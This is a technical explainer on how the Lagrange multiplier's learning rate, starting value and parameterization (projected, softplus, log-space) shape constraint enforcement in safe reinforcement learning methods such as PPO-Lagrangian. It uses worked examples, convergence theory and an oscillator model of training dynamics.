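# Learning Rate, Starting Value and Parameterization of the Lagrange Multiplier in Safe Reinforcement Learning

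## How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a cost limit during training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its surroundings (the state), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. An episode is a sequence of such steps from start to finish. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training changes the network to increase the expected total reward per episode, the return. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at every step, the cost, which stands for harm or risk. The agent should still earn a high return, but its expected total cost per episode must stay within a limit that the designer chooses. Lagrangian methods, a widely used family of algorithms for this problem, multiply the cost by a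 weight called the Lagrange multiplier, subtract the result from the reward, and adjust the multiplier during training.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one task, a robot earns reward for driving to a series of goals and incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside a marked hazard. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit in the paper's experiments is 25, so an acceptable policy spends at most 25 steps per episode inside a hazard, on average.

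A designer could instead fix the weight by hand, but small changes in a fixed weight can have very large effects. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred massive costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A weight that works for one robot can also fail for another. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25 percent. A fixed weight of 0.1 achieved this on four of them, but the humanoid ended at 28.5 percent and the swimmer at 32.8. With a weight of 100, the humanoid ended even higher, at 30.5 percent. When the weight could adapt, the six robots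 finished between 15.2 and 26.7 percent, with three slightly over the limit.

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function; the constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost the problem is

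maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R its return, J_C its episodic cost (the expected total cost of an episode) and d the cost limit. The difference g = J_C − d is the violation, which is positive when the policy breaks the constraint.

The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Training maximizes L over policies and minimizes it over the multiplier λ. If the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, g is positive and a larger λ makes L smaller, so the minimization raises λ without bound until the policy changes. If the cost is below the limit, the minimization lowers λ towards zero. Training can therefore settle only where the cost equals the limit, or where λ is zero and the constraint does not bind. For any given λ, the term λd is constant and does not affect which policy is best, so the cost limit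 influences the policy only through λ.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this reformulation has the same optimal value as the constrained problem, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. This needed proof because the constrained problem is not convex, and the two values can differ for nonconvex problems. The proof covers discounted totals and unrestricted policies. For neural networks, the gap shrinks as the network becomes able to approximate any policy. The theorem applies only to the optimum and does not describe the training that leads to it.

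### One epoch of PPO-Lagrangian

Most of the evidence concerns PPO-Lagrangian. This algorithm is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions more probable when they turned out better than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one round. PPO-Lagrangian repeats the following cycle, called an epoch.

The agent first collects episodes with its current policy. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps per epoch, or 30 episodes. The average total cost of these episodes is a noisy estimate of J_C. Training ran for 10 million steps, so a multiplier updated once per epoch changes only about 333 times.

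The multiplier then takes a gradient step. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −g, so a step that lowers L adds a multiple of the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

Here η is the multiplier's learning rate, and the projection, which takes the maximum with zero, keeps λ from going negative and rewarding cost. Suppose λ = 0.5, η = 0.01, the cost limit d is 25, and the latest episodes cost 65 on average. The violation is 40, so the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.9. If the next batch costs 15, it falls to 0.8. If λ had been 0.05 before that second step, the sum would have been −0.05 and the projection would have set it to zero. Because cost cannot go below zero, λ can fall by at most 0.25 in an epoch with these settings, whereas a batch costing 200 would raise it by 1.75. The rule is still used, for example in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*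 (2026), which has one multiplier for each of several constraints.

The critics are two neural networks that predict future reward and future cost from a given state. Each is trained to match the totals the agent experienced, and their predictions serve as a baseline for judging actions. The reward advantage A_R is how much more reward an action brought than the reward critic predicted, and the cost advantage A_C is the same comparison for cost. The critics normally use discounted totals, in which later steps count for less, while the multiplier in the Safety Gym setting is updated using the plain sum of costs over the episode.

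The policy update combines the two advantages into one:

A = A_R − λA_C.

An exercise in Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets A_R = 3, A_C = 0.8 and λ = 2. The combined advantage, A_R − λA_C, is then 1.4, so the update makes the action more likely. With λ = 4 it would be −0.2, and the update would make the same action less likely. PPO multiplies the combined advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 so that moving further doesn't improve the objective. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives this form of the loss in full.

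Implementations differ in the order of these steps. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, gives a call sequence for PPO-Lagrangian that updates the multiplier before the policy, although the accompanying text puts the multiplier update last. If a batch exceeds the cost limit, updating λ first applies the higher λ to the policy update on that same batch, while updating it last delays this effect by one epoch.

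### The optimal multiplier as an exchange rate

The multiplier at the solution, λ*, is the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is loosened. In a one-variable example from Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, the problem is to minimize (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1, with objective value 1 and λ* = 2. Relaxing the bound by 0.01 lowers the objective by 0.0199, which is close to 2 × 0.01. Relaxing it by a whole unit lowers the objective by 1 rather than 2, because the rate holds only close to the current limit.

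The same reading carries over to reinforcement learning. Let P(d) be the highest return that any policy can reach under limit d. Because the duality gap is zero, no policy has a Lagrangian value above P(d) when λ = λ*. Now take the best policy under a looser limit d + δ. Its cost exceeds d by at most δ, so its return exceeds its Lagrangian value by at most λ*δ, and therefore

P(d + δ) ≤ P(d) + λ*δ.

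*Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) gives a more general form of this argument. Where P is smooth, λ* equals its slope. In Safety Gym, a λ* of 0.2 would mean that allowing one more unsafe step per episode raises the return by about 0.2. *CLAUSE* (2025), which concerns agents that reason over a knowledge graph under token and latency budgets, applies the idea to computing resources. Its optimal multiplier on tokens is the accuracy gained per additional token.

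The optimal multiplier λ* depends on the units of reward and cost, and on the cost limit. Multiplying every reward by ten raises λ* tenfold, though the task has not changed. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between return and cost on eight tasks by training with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. In a task where a robot circles inside a boundary, return dropped steeply when cost had to go below about 20, but allowing more cost above 20 raised return only a little. The best multiplier differed considerably between tasks, even though their code rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Their curve for a hopping robot is steep at low cost, flatter in the middle and steep again above a cost of about 300. The last steep section conflicts with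 theory, because Paternain and colleagues proved that P is concave, so each further unit of cost should add no more return than the one before. The most likely explanation is that trained networks fall short of the optimum by varying amounts. The researchers also smoothed noisy results, which may also have affected the curve.

Nobody can write down λ* before training, because it is the slope of a curve made of optimal policies, and finding those policies is the task itself. Paternain and colleagues remark that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost of the resulting policy. A brute-force search is possible but takes a lot of computation. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 runs per task, ten for each multiplier, at 35 million steps a run. The value they selected for the circling task at a limit of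 25 then produced an average cost of 4.75, and the one for a box-pushing task produced 28.05.

A Lagrangian method therefore has to look for λ* while the policy is still learning, and several design choices shape that search:

- the learning rate η, which sets how far the multiplier moves for a given violation;
- the initial multiplier λ0, its value before the first update;
- the representation, since a program can store λ itself or compute it from an unconstrained number through a function whose output is always positive;
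- the optimizer, which may take the plain gradient step above or rescale it, as the popular optimizer Adam does;
- the scaling of the policy's objective, which many programs divide by 1 + λ.

OmniSafe's developers warn that a large starting value λ0 or learning rate η may lead to low reward, and a small one to constraint violations. This rule of thumb treats the two settings as interchangeable, which they may not be. In an early test of λ0, Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 for a simple point-shaped robot. The robot kept to the limit, but its return could be substantially lower.

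### Judging a training run

Four outcomes matter for comparing such choices. Final return and final cost are averages over the last part of training, such as the last 5 percent in Spoor and colleagues' work. The cost rate is the total training cost divided by the number of environment steps. Early violation is cost above the limit early in training, before the multiplier has adjusted.

Ray and colleagues argued for the cost rate because it counts everything unsafe the agent did and allows comparison between runs of different length. It is also easy to interpret: with 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average episode during training was just within the limit. They conceded that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that high costs early in a very long run have little effect on the final rate.

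A run can meet the limit on final cost but exceed it on cost rate. In a run of 10 million steps, for example, the episodic cost might be 60 for the first 6 million and 20 from then on. The final cost of 20 is within the limit of 25, but the cost rate is 0.044 because the agent was over the limit for 60 percent of training. If the cost instead drops from 60 to 20 after only 1 million steps, the cost rate is 0.024 and the run meets the limit on both measures. Its first thousand episodes still contain 60,000 unsafe steps, 35,000 more than the limit would have allowed. Early violation therefore has to be measured separately, usually from the curve of episodic cost over time.

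Published averages show a similar but less clear pattern. Across the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three runs in each, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended with 2.6 percent of the excess cost of ordinary PPO, but its cost rate over training was 24.5 percent of PPO's. Part of that difference arises because the cost rate includes cost that the limit permits. The reduction in cost came with a lower return, 24 percent of PPO's.

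As Achiam and colleagues point out, an algorithm that learns its multiplier alongside the policy guarantees constraint satisfaction only at convergence, so any earlier policy may violate the limit. If λ starts at zero, the first policy updates do not penalize cost, and the penalty grows only after violations occur. The multiplier can also overshoot and oscillate around λ*, causing more violations later in training.

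Cost can also exceed the limit later in training. In the circle task with the four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues' Lagrangian baseline stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. Running made the constraint much harder to satisfy. The multiplier needed to enforce the limit rose faster than the update could raise the actual multiplier, and cost spiked. They argued that a high λ0 does not generally prevent this, because the multiplier may already have fallen by the time the agent discovers the new behaviour.

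## What theory says about step size and starting value

Under the projected update, the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Let g_k be the violation in epoch k and λ_k the multiplier before that epoch's update. Taking the maximum with zero can only raise the result, so

λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + ηg_k.

Moving λ_k to the left and adding up K updates cancels all the multipliers in between (a telescoping sum). This leaves

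g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1} ≤ (λ_K − λ0)/η,

with equality if the projection never has to replace a negative value.

Suppose a task needs λ = 1 and training starts at λ0 = 0.001. At η = 0.035, λ reaches 1 once the summed violation is 0.999/0.035 = 28.5. At η = 0.001, the sum must reach 999. If the average episode cost is 65 in every epoch and the limit is 25, this takes one epoch at the higher rate and 25 at the lower. With 30 episodes per epoch, as in the simpler Safety Gym runs, a summed violation of 999 means about 30,000 more unsafe steps than the limit allows.

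The sum counts epochs below the limit as negative, so a run could satisfy the bound while going far above and below the limit. A second inequality covers only the violations. An epoch below the limit cannot raise λ, so the positive violations must add up to at least (λ_K − λ0)/η, however the policy behaves and whether or not the projection acts. The 28.5 and 999 units are therefore the smallest total violations that can bring λ to 1. Both inequalities assume a plain gradient step and do not hold with the Adam optimizer. The first also fails if the program caps λ from above, as many proofs do. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) confines λ to an interval from 0 to some U greater than λ*.

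Values of η and λ0 are hard to interpret without the units of reward and cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant requires multiplying η and λ0 by the same constant to keep the learning dynamics unchanged. η is even more sensitive to the units of cost. Dividing every cost by ten makes λ* ten times larger and each violation ten times smaller, so η has to be a hundred times larger.

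### Starting at the right value

If λ0 = λ* and the run also ends at λ*, the right-hand side of the bound is zero, so in principle a good starting value removes the need for any net violation. Tessler and colleagues set λ0 = 0.6 to shorten the initial convergence in a grid world where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. Their multiplier learning rate was 0.000025. The violation in this task is a failure probability minus its limit, which cannot exceed 1, so the plain update would have taken at least 24,000 steps to raise λ from zero to 0.6.

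If λ starts too high, it can take many epochs to come down, because it falls only while the agent stays below the limit. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.001, λ can drop by at most 0.025 per epoch, so an excess of 1 takes at least 40 epochs to disappear. With η = 0.035, it could disappear in two epochs.

Stooke and colleagues note that the multiplier may drift away from λ* even when λ0 = λ*, because each iteration only partly optimizes the policy. The value λ* is the right penalty weight for a policy that has fully adapted to it, which an untrained policy has not. For example, a robot with λ* = 1 might barely move at first and incur a cost of 5 against a limit of 25. Each epoch at that cost lowers λ by 20η, so the multiplier reaches zero after two epochs at η = 0.035 and after 50 at η = 0.001. If the robot instead starts above the limit, λ climbs past λ* and later penalizes cost too heavily.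 The learning rate therefore determines how long the starting value matters, which is one reason the two settings are not interchangeable.

The multiplier needed to hold the current policy at the limit can also change as the agent learns. If it rises by 0.01 per epoch, λ can keep up only when η times the violation is 0.01, which requires a constant violation of 10 at η = 0.001 or about 0.3 at η = 0.035. Achiam and colleagues saw an abrupt version of this when their four-legged robot learned to run and its cost spiked.

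### The case for a slow multiplier

So far everything favours a large η, but the standard convergence proofs require the multiplier to move slowly. Tessler and colleagues give a typical set of conditions. Write η_k for the multiplier's step size at update k and p_k for the policy's:

- the sums of η_k and of p_k are both infinite, so that neither variable can stall before it arrives;
- the sums of η_k² and p_k² are finite, so that random errors in the estimates average out;
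- η_k/p_k tends to zero, so that the multiplier eventually looks frozen from the policy's point of view.

The proof then treats the variables one at a time. The critic, which has the largest steps, converges while the policy and multiplier hardly change. The policy then converges for a nearly constant λ. The multiplier moves as if the policy had already adapted to each new value of λ, and the process converges to a local saddle point of the Lagrangian. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the same order for a network that outputs a separate multiplier for every state. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) adds a learned Lyapunov function, a tool for certifying stability, between the policy and the multiplier in this order, so the multiplier still moves slowest.

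Tessler and colleagues also assume that every local minimum of the cost is feasible, which lets them conclude that the final policy meets the limit. Without this assumption, they say, the algorithm still reaches a stationary point, but that point may violate the constraint.

These conditions say nothing about a run of 333 updates. They concern only the infinite tail of the step-size sequence, so one could change the first 333 values at will and all three would still hold. Convergence also does not depend on λ0. A fixed step size, the usual choice in practice, violates the second condition and the third. Tessler and colleagues' own robot experiments come close to a fixed step: η started at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and decayed by a factor of 1 − 10⁻⁹, which over a million samples lowers it by at most 0.1 percent. Strictly speaking, such a geometric decay also violates the first condition, because the steps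 add up to a finite total. Their critic's learning rate was half the policy's, although the proof wants the critic to be faster. (Nominal rates are a rough guide to actual speed, since the gradients they multiply have different sizes.)

Stooke and colleagues argue that when the multiplier changes slowly, many policies violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The summed-violation bound quantifies this effect, since the required violation grows as 1/η.

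### Results for finite runs

Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) prove a finite-time convergence rate, rather than convergence only in the infinite limit, for algorithms that train a policy, a critic and a multiplier at three different speeds. Their step sizes shrink as t^−0.4 for the critic, t^−0.6 for the policy and t^−1 for the multiplier, where t counts environment steps. The smallest squared gradient of the Lagrangian seen so far then shrinks roughly as t^−0.4, down to a floor that depends on the critic's accuracy. One term in the bound is t raised to the policy's exponent minus the multiplier's, here 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. If the two exponents were equal, that term would never shrink and the bound would be useless. The theorem does not bound constraint violation, because the gradient is taken with respect to the policy, and a policy can be stationary for a multiplier that is far too small and still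 exceed the cost limit.

Other analyses keep the step size fixed. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) starts from the squared distance between λ_k and some comparison value λ, and sums its changes over the run. In the notation used here, if no violation exceeds G in size, the result is

average of g_k(λ − λ_k) ≤ (λ0 − λ)²/(2ηK) + ηG²/2.

The left side is the extra penalty that a constant multiplier λ would have imposed, compared with the multipliers actually used. Together with a similar bound for the policy, this inequality limits the average violation. On the right, the first term comes from a poor starting value and falls as η grows, while the second comes from large steps and rises with η. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) uses the same argument with λ0 = 0, which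 leaves the first term at its full size.

The right side is smallest at η = |λ0 − λ|/(G√K). For a distance |λ0 − λ| of 1, violations of at most G = 40 and K = 333 updates, this gives η ≈ 0.0014. But a Safety Gym robot could in principle spend all 1,000 steps of an episode inside a hazard, which is a violation of 975. With G = 975, the formula gives η ≈ 0.00006. The formula is more useful for showing how η should change than for setting its exact value. η should be smaller when the starting value is closer to the target or the run is longer.

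Such results also concern an average over training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, stress that most guarantees for methods of this kind hold for a mixture policy, which requires storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for deployment. If cost alternates between 45 and 5 and the limit is 25, the mixture's average cost equals the limit, but half of its policies exceed the limit by 20. Practitioners deploy the last policy, and in Lu and colleagues' two-action example, a standard method's latest policy keeps oscillating as training continues.

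Their remedy adds a bonus for random actions to the policy's objective and shrinks λ slightly at every step. When the policy is only partly optimized, with n policy updates for each multiplier update, and starts from a good initial policy, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^n) policy-gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1 the exponent is 3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times the computation. As n grows, the exponent approaches 2, at which halving the error takes about 4 times the computation. These results cover small problems with a table of states, and policies that are log-linear in fixed features, but not neural networks.

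### The case against a fast multiplier

If the multiplier moves about as fast as the policy, the two can chase each other. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked this out in the 1980s for neural networks with equality constraints, and Stooke and colleagues applied their analysis to safe reinforcement learning. One number is enough to see the mechanism. Let x be the policy's episodic cost and x_u the cost it would settle at without any penalty. Reward learning pulls x towards x_u at rate a, and the penalty pushes it down:

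x′ = −a(x − x_u) − λ
λ′ = α(x − d)

A prime denotes the rate of change over training time, and α is the multiplier's speed relative to the policy's. (For small steps η and p, α = η/p.) At rest, x = d and λ* = a(x_u − d). Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + ax′ + α(x − d) = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The learning rate α is the spring's stiffness. The friction a comes from the curvature of the return, or how sharply return falls as cost moves away from x_u.

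Let training start at the unconstrained optimum, x = x_u, with λ0 = 0, so that x is initially at rest. For α below a²/4, cost approaches the limit from above without crossing it. For very small α this takes a time of about a/α. Critical damping, the fastest approach without oscillation, occurs at α = a²/4. Above that, cost first falls below the limit by a fraction exp(−πa/√(4α − a²)) of the initial violation and then swings back. With a = 1 and an initial violation of 1, the equation gives:

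| α | Highest λ, relative to λ* | First dip below the limit | Next rise above it | Net summed violation | Violation above the limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | none | none | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | none | none | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 16% | 2.7% | 1 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 44% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The first overshoot is on the safe side of the limit and reduces return. The system violates the limit again half a cycle later. Raising α from 1 to 4 cuts the net sum by 75 percent, exactly as expected from the telescoping argument, but the violation above the limit falls by only 40 percent because later swings add some back. The larger α also doesn't make the system settle sooner, because once it oscillates, the swings die out at the rate a/2 regardless of α.

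Under the same equation, with α = 1 and a perfect starting value (λ0 = λ*), cost reaches the limit in half the time, and the violation up to that point is 0.55 instead of 1.30. The dip that follows is deeper, at 30 percent instead of 16. A dip must occur because the net violation is now zero, so time below the limit has to offset any early excess.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) derives the same one-dimensional system and states that plain gradient steps on the multiplier cannot achieve critical damping. The claim holds at the fixed learning rate the paper plots, α = 1 with a = 1. Lowering α to 0.25 would achieve critical damping, but the system would then settle half as fast as with the paper's modified update. In a small nonconvex problem with two variables, the paper reports that plain steps of 0.005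 missed the optimum, while steps of 0.01 reached it with oscillations.

If the objective is linear, a is zero and nothing damps the oscillations. Platt and Barr saw this when they used their method to decode noisy signals, a problem with a linear objective. With some damping, the oscillations die out. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* shows this in a physical circuit, where voltages go through damped oscillations around the constraint after an increase in the constraint forces. For safe reinforcement learning, the undamped case suggests that oscillation is most likely in ranges where return rises almost in proportion to allowed cost, although nobody appears to have tested this directly.

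### Integral control and the quarter-cycle lag

A feedback controller measures an error and adjusts an input to remove it. Here the error is the violation and the input is λ. Without the projection, the standard update unrolls to

λ_K = λ0 + η(g_0 + … + g_{K−1}),

so the input depends on the accumulated error. Control engineers call this integral control. Because λ keeps growing while any violation lasts, integral control tolerates no persistent error, unlike a fixed penalty.

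The multiplier λ adjusts too late. It rises for as long as cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit and the policy needs no further push. It then stays too high while cost falls below the limit. In a steady oscillation, λ trails cost by a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees). Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in a four-legged Safety Gym robot with a cost limit of 200, and call it characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers. Their remedy adds terms that respond to the current violation and to its rate of change.

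With an inequality constraint, an agent that stays below the limit for a long time would drive a pure integrator far into negative values, a problem known as windup. *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why a pure integrator is unsuitable for such constraints. Projection, which sets λ to zero whenever an update would make it negative, prevents windup. Without projection, 100 epochs at 20 below the limit would accumulate 2,000 units of slack, and the agent could later exceed the limit by the same total before λ returned to its earlier value. With projection, further slack has no effect once λ reaches zero.

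### Where the oscillator model is too simple

In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, raising the multiplier's learning rate shrank the cost oscillations and eventually removed them, though the highest rates reduced return. The spring equation predicts that a higher rate makes the oscillations larger. The results may differ because x_u is constant in the equation, whereas a real agent keeps finding new ways to earn reward. A fast multiplier follows such changes more closely, as the earlier example of a rising multiplier showed, and this may outweigh the extra oscillation. The equation also leaves out at least four other things.

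If episode costs have a standard deviation of 60, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 11. This noise alone moves λ by about 0.4 per epoch at η = 0.035, and by about 0.01 at η = 0.001. The telescoping bound still holds for the estimated violations, but these can differ from the true ones.

**Non-convexity.** With many policy parameters, the friction a becomes a matrix equal to the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Platt and Barr's convergence proof needs this matrix to be positive definite, which means there is friction in every direction. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning of Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Weak Derivatives* (2011) reports from numerical examples that the corresponding condition at the optimum "seldom holds in the MDP case". When the condition fails, small swings can grow. The damping also changes during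 training because the matrix depends on λ.

**Clipping at zero.** The spring equation allows λ to be negative. In the example above with α = 16, λ would fall to about −1.2 on the first downswing. The projection stops λ at zero, and the equation then does not apply until cost exceeds the limit again.

**Delayed cost estimates.** Multiplier updates use costs from completed episodes, and some programs average them over several past batches, which adds delay. Without delay, oscillations in the spring equation always die out if a is positive, but with delay they can grow. For a = 1 and α = 1, they grow once the delay exceeds 1.15 time units, where one unit is the time reward learning needs to close about 63 percent of the gap to x_u. This threshold is 0.26 units at α = 4 and 5.5 units at α = 0.25. A multiplier learning rate that is stable with fresh cost estimates may therefore be unstable with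 a long moving average.

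## Softplus, log-space, projected and Adam-optimized multipliers

The derivations so far assume that a program stores λ directly and updates it by adding η times the violation. Many programs instead compute λ from an unconstrained number u, use the Adam optimizer to compute the step, or do both. With the same η and λ0, these choices can make the multiplier change a thousand times more slowly, and some can make it explode.

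### Representing a number that must not be negative

The simplest option is the projected update used so far. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints rather than fixed penalties in deep learning, uses this rule and notes that multipliers typically start at zero. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which the multiplier keeps its starting value.

A softplus multiplier is λ = log(1 + e^u), where u is the raw parameter. For u = −5, 0 and 5, λ is 0.0067, 0.69 and 5.0067, so λ is close to e^u when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above zero. Starting at a chosen λ0 requires u = log(e^λ0 − 1), which is −6.9 for λ0 = 0.001. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses softplus multipliers, and in some of the methods it compares, a neural network outputs a separate multiplier for each state. Before the softplus is applied, a new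 network's outputs are usually near zero, so these multipliers start near 0.69 unless the designer adds an offset.

A log-space multiplier, λ = e^u, is common in soft actor-critic (SAC), which requires the policy to keep a minimum entropy, or randomness. The weight on entropy, called the temperature, is a Lagrange multiplier for that requirement. Implementations often optimize the temperature's logarithm to keep the temperature positive, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) also optimizes the log-temperature, for diffusion policies.

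Storing u leaves open which gradient to apply to it. One option is to differentiate the multiplier's loss, −λg, with respect to u, which gives −g times dλ/du by the chain rule. The other is to drop the factor dλ/du and minimize −ug. Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, describes the second option for SAC's temperature. The temperature's gradient is applied directly to the raw parameter, a form of mirror descent, so that it does not vanish when the temperature is close to zero. In log-space, a plain gradient step on −ug adds ηg to u and therefore multiplies λ by e^(ηg).

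### How far one plain gradient step moves λ

For softplus, e^λ = 1 + e^u, so the slope dλ/du = e^u/(1 + e^u) equals 1 − e^−λ. A chain-rule step raises u by ηg(1 − e^−λ), and converting this to a change in λ multiplies it by the slope again. A small step therefore moves λ by (1 − e^−λ)² times ηg. With the linear loss, λ moves by the slope times ηg, without the square. In log-space the slope is λ, so the corresponding factors are λ² and λ.

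The last three columns give the factor by which each form multiplies ηg:

| Form | Change in λ for a small step | At λ = 0.001 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected | ηg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, chain rule | (1 − e^−λ)² ηg | 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Softplus, loss linear in u | (1 − e^−λ) ηg | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Log-space, chain rule | λ² ηg | 0.000001 | 1 | 25 |
| Log-space, loss linear in u (multiplicative) | λ ηg | 0.001 | 1 | 5 |

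Suppose λ and η are both 0.001 and the violation is 40. The projected update raises λ to 0.041. The two forms with a linear loss raise it to 0.00104, and the two chain-rule forms to 0.00100004. A starting value of 0.001 is therefore practically zero for a projected multiplier, which grows well past it in one epoch, whereas the multiplier in the other forms hardly moves from there.

The same effect appears over a whole run in the total violation needed to raise λ. As shown in the previous section, this total is at least (λ_K − λ0)/η for the projected update. With a linear loss, the same sum applies to u, so the total is exactly (u_K − u_0)/η. For log-space with the chain rule, each small step lowers 1/λ by about ηg, so the total is about (1/λ0 − 1/λ_K)/η. Softplus with the chain rule needs slightly more. The table applies these formulas to a rise from 0.001 to 1 at η = 0.035.

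| Form | Total violation needed | Epochs at a steady violation of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected | 28.5 | 1 |
| Log-space, loss linear in u | 197 | 5 |
| Softplus, loss linear in u | 213 | 6 |
| Log-space, chain rule | about 28,500 | about 720 |
| Softplus, chain rule | about 28,800 | about 720 |

The chain-rule forms would need more than twice the 333 updates of a Safety Gym run. At 30 episodes per epoch, a total violation of 28,500 amounts to about 856,000 unsafe steps beyond what the limit allows. The linear-loss forms are slowed much less here, because ηg is 1.4 and each epoch multiplies a small λ by about 4. They would be slow in a task where the violation is a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

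Log-space with the chain rule has the opposite problem once λ is large, because its updates become too big. At λ = 1, an epoch with a violation of 40 raises u by 1.4 and λ to 4.06. A second epoch with the same violation raises u by 5.7 and λ to about 1,185. If cost then falls one unit below the limit, u drops by 41 and λ ends near 10^−15, where it is frozen again. The small-step factors understate these jumps because they ignore the curvature of the exponential. A smaller η would prevent the jumps but make the slow start slower. Softplus avoids them because its factor never exceeds 1.

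Even without an explosion, the factor makes the effective learning rate depend on the task. Near the solution, a log-space multiplier with the chain rule behaves like a projected one with learning rate λ*²η. An η that suits a task with λ* = 1 is effectively 25 times higher for a task with λ* = 5 and 25 times lower for one with λ* = 0.2. According to the spring analysis in the previous section, the same η could make the multiplier oscillate in one task and converge slowly in the other.

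The multiplicative update is less sensitive to the choice of reward and cost units. Multiplying all rewards by ten requires a tenfold increase in both η and λ0 under the projected rule, but only in λ0 under the multiplicative rule, because its steps are already proportional to λ. Dividing all costs by ten requires a hundredfold increase in η under the projected rule and a tenfold increase under the multiplicative rule. Softplus lacks this advantage because it changes from multiplicative to additive behaviour around λ = 1, regardless of the task's units.

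*World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which fine-tunes motion planners, passes one raw parameter for progress and one for each safety constraint through a softmax. The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1, so no weight can grow without bound. With one constraint, the slope of its weight λ with respect to its raw parameter is λ(1 − λ), so a plain chain-rule step moves λ by λ²(1 − λ)² times ηg. This factor is at most 1/16 and approaches 0 as λ nears 0 or 1. The paper describes its multipliers as a bounded stand-in for the largest violation, and associates the usual optimality conditions of constrained optimization with unbounded multipliers.

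### Behaviour near zero

If the constraint does not bind, the optimal multiplier is zero. A projected multiplier can reach exactly zero, and under plain gradient steps a single epoch with cost above the limit raises it again. With a learning rate of η = 0.035, a violation of 10 raises it from 0 to 0.35.

A log-space multiplier cannot start at zero, because the logarithm of zero is not finite, and it cannot reach zero in a finite number of steps. The same holds for a softplus multiplier. The small penalty that remains is usually harmless. For example, at λ = 0.001, 25 unsafe steps lower the penalized objective by only 0.025. But it is difficult to raise λ again when the constraint starts to bind.

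If the loss is linear in u, u keeps falling while the agent stays below the limit, which causes the windup that projection prevents. If the loss is instead linear in λ, the chain rule makes the gradient for u shrink along with λ, which slows the fall of u and its recovery equally. In log-space, 1/λ then rises by about η for every unit of slack and falls by the same amount for every unit of violation, so λ returns to its earlier value only after the total violation matches the total slack.

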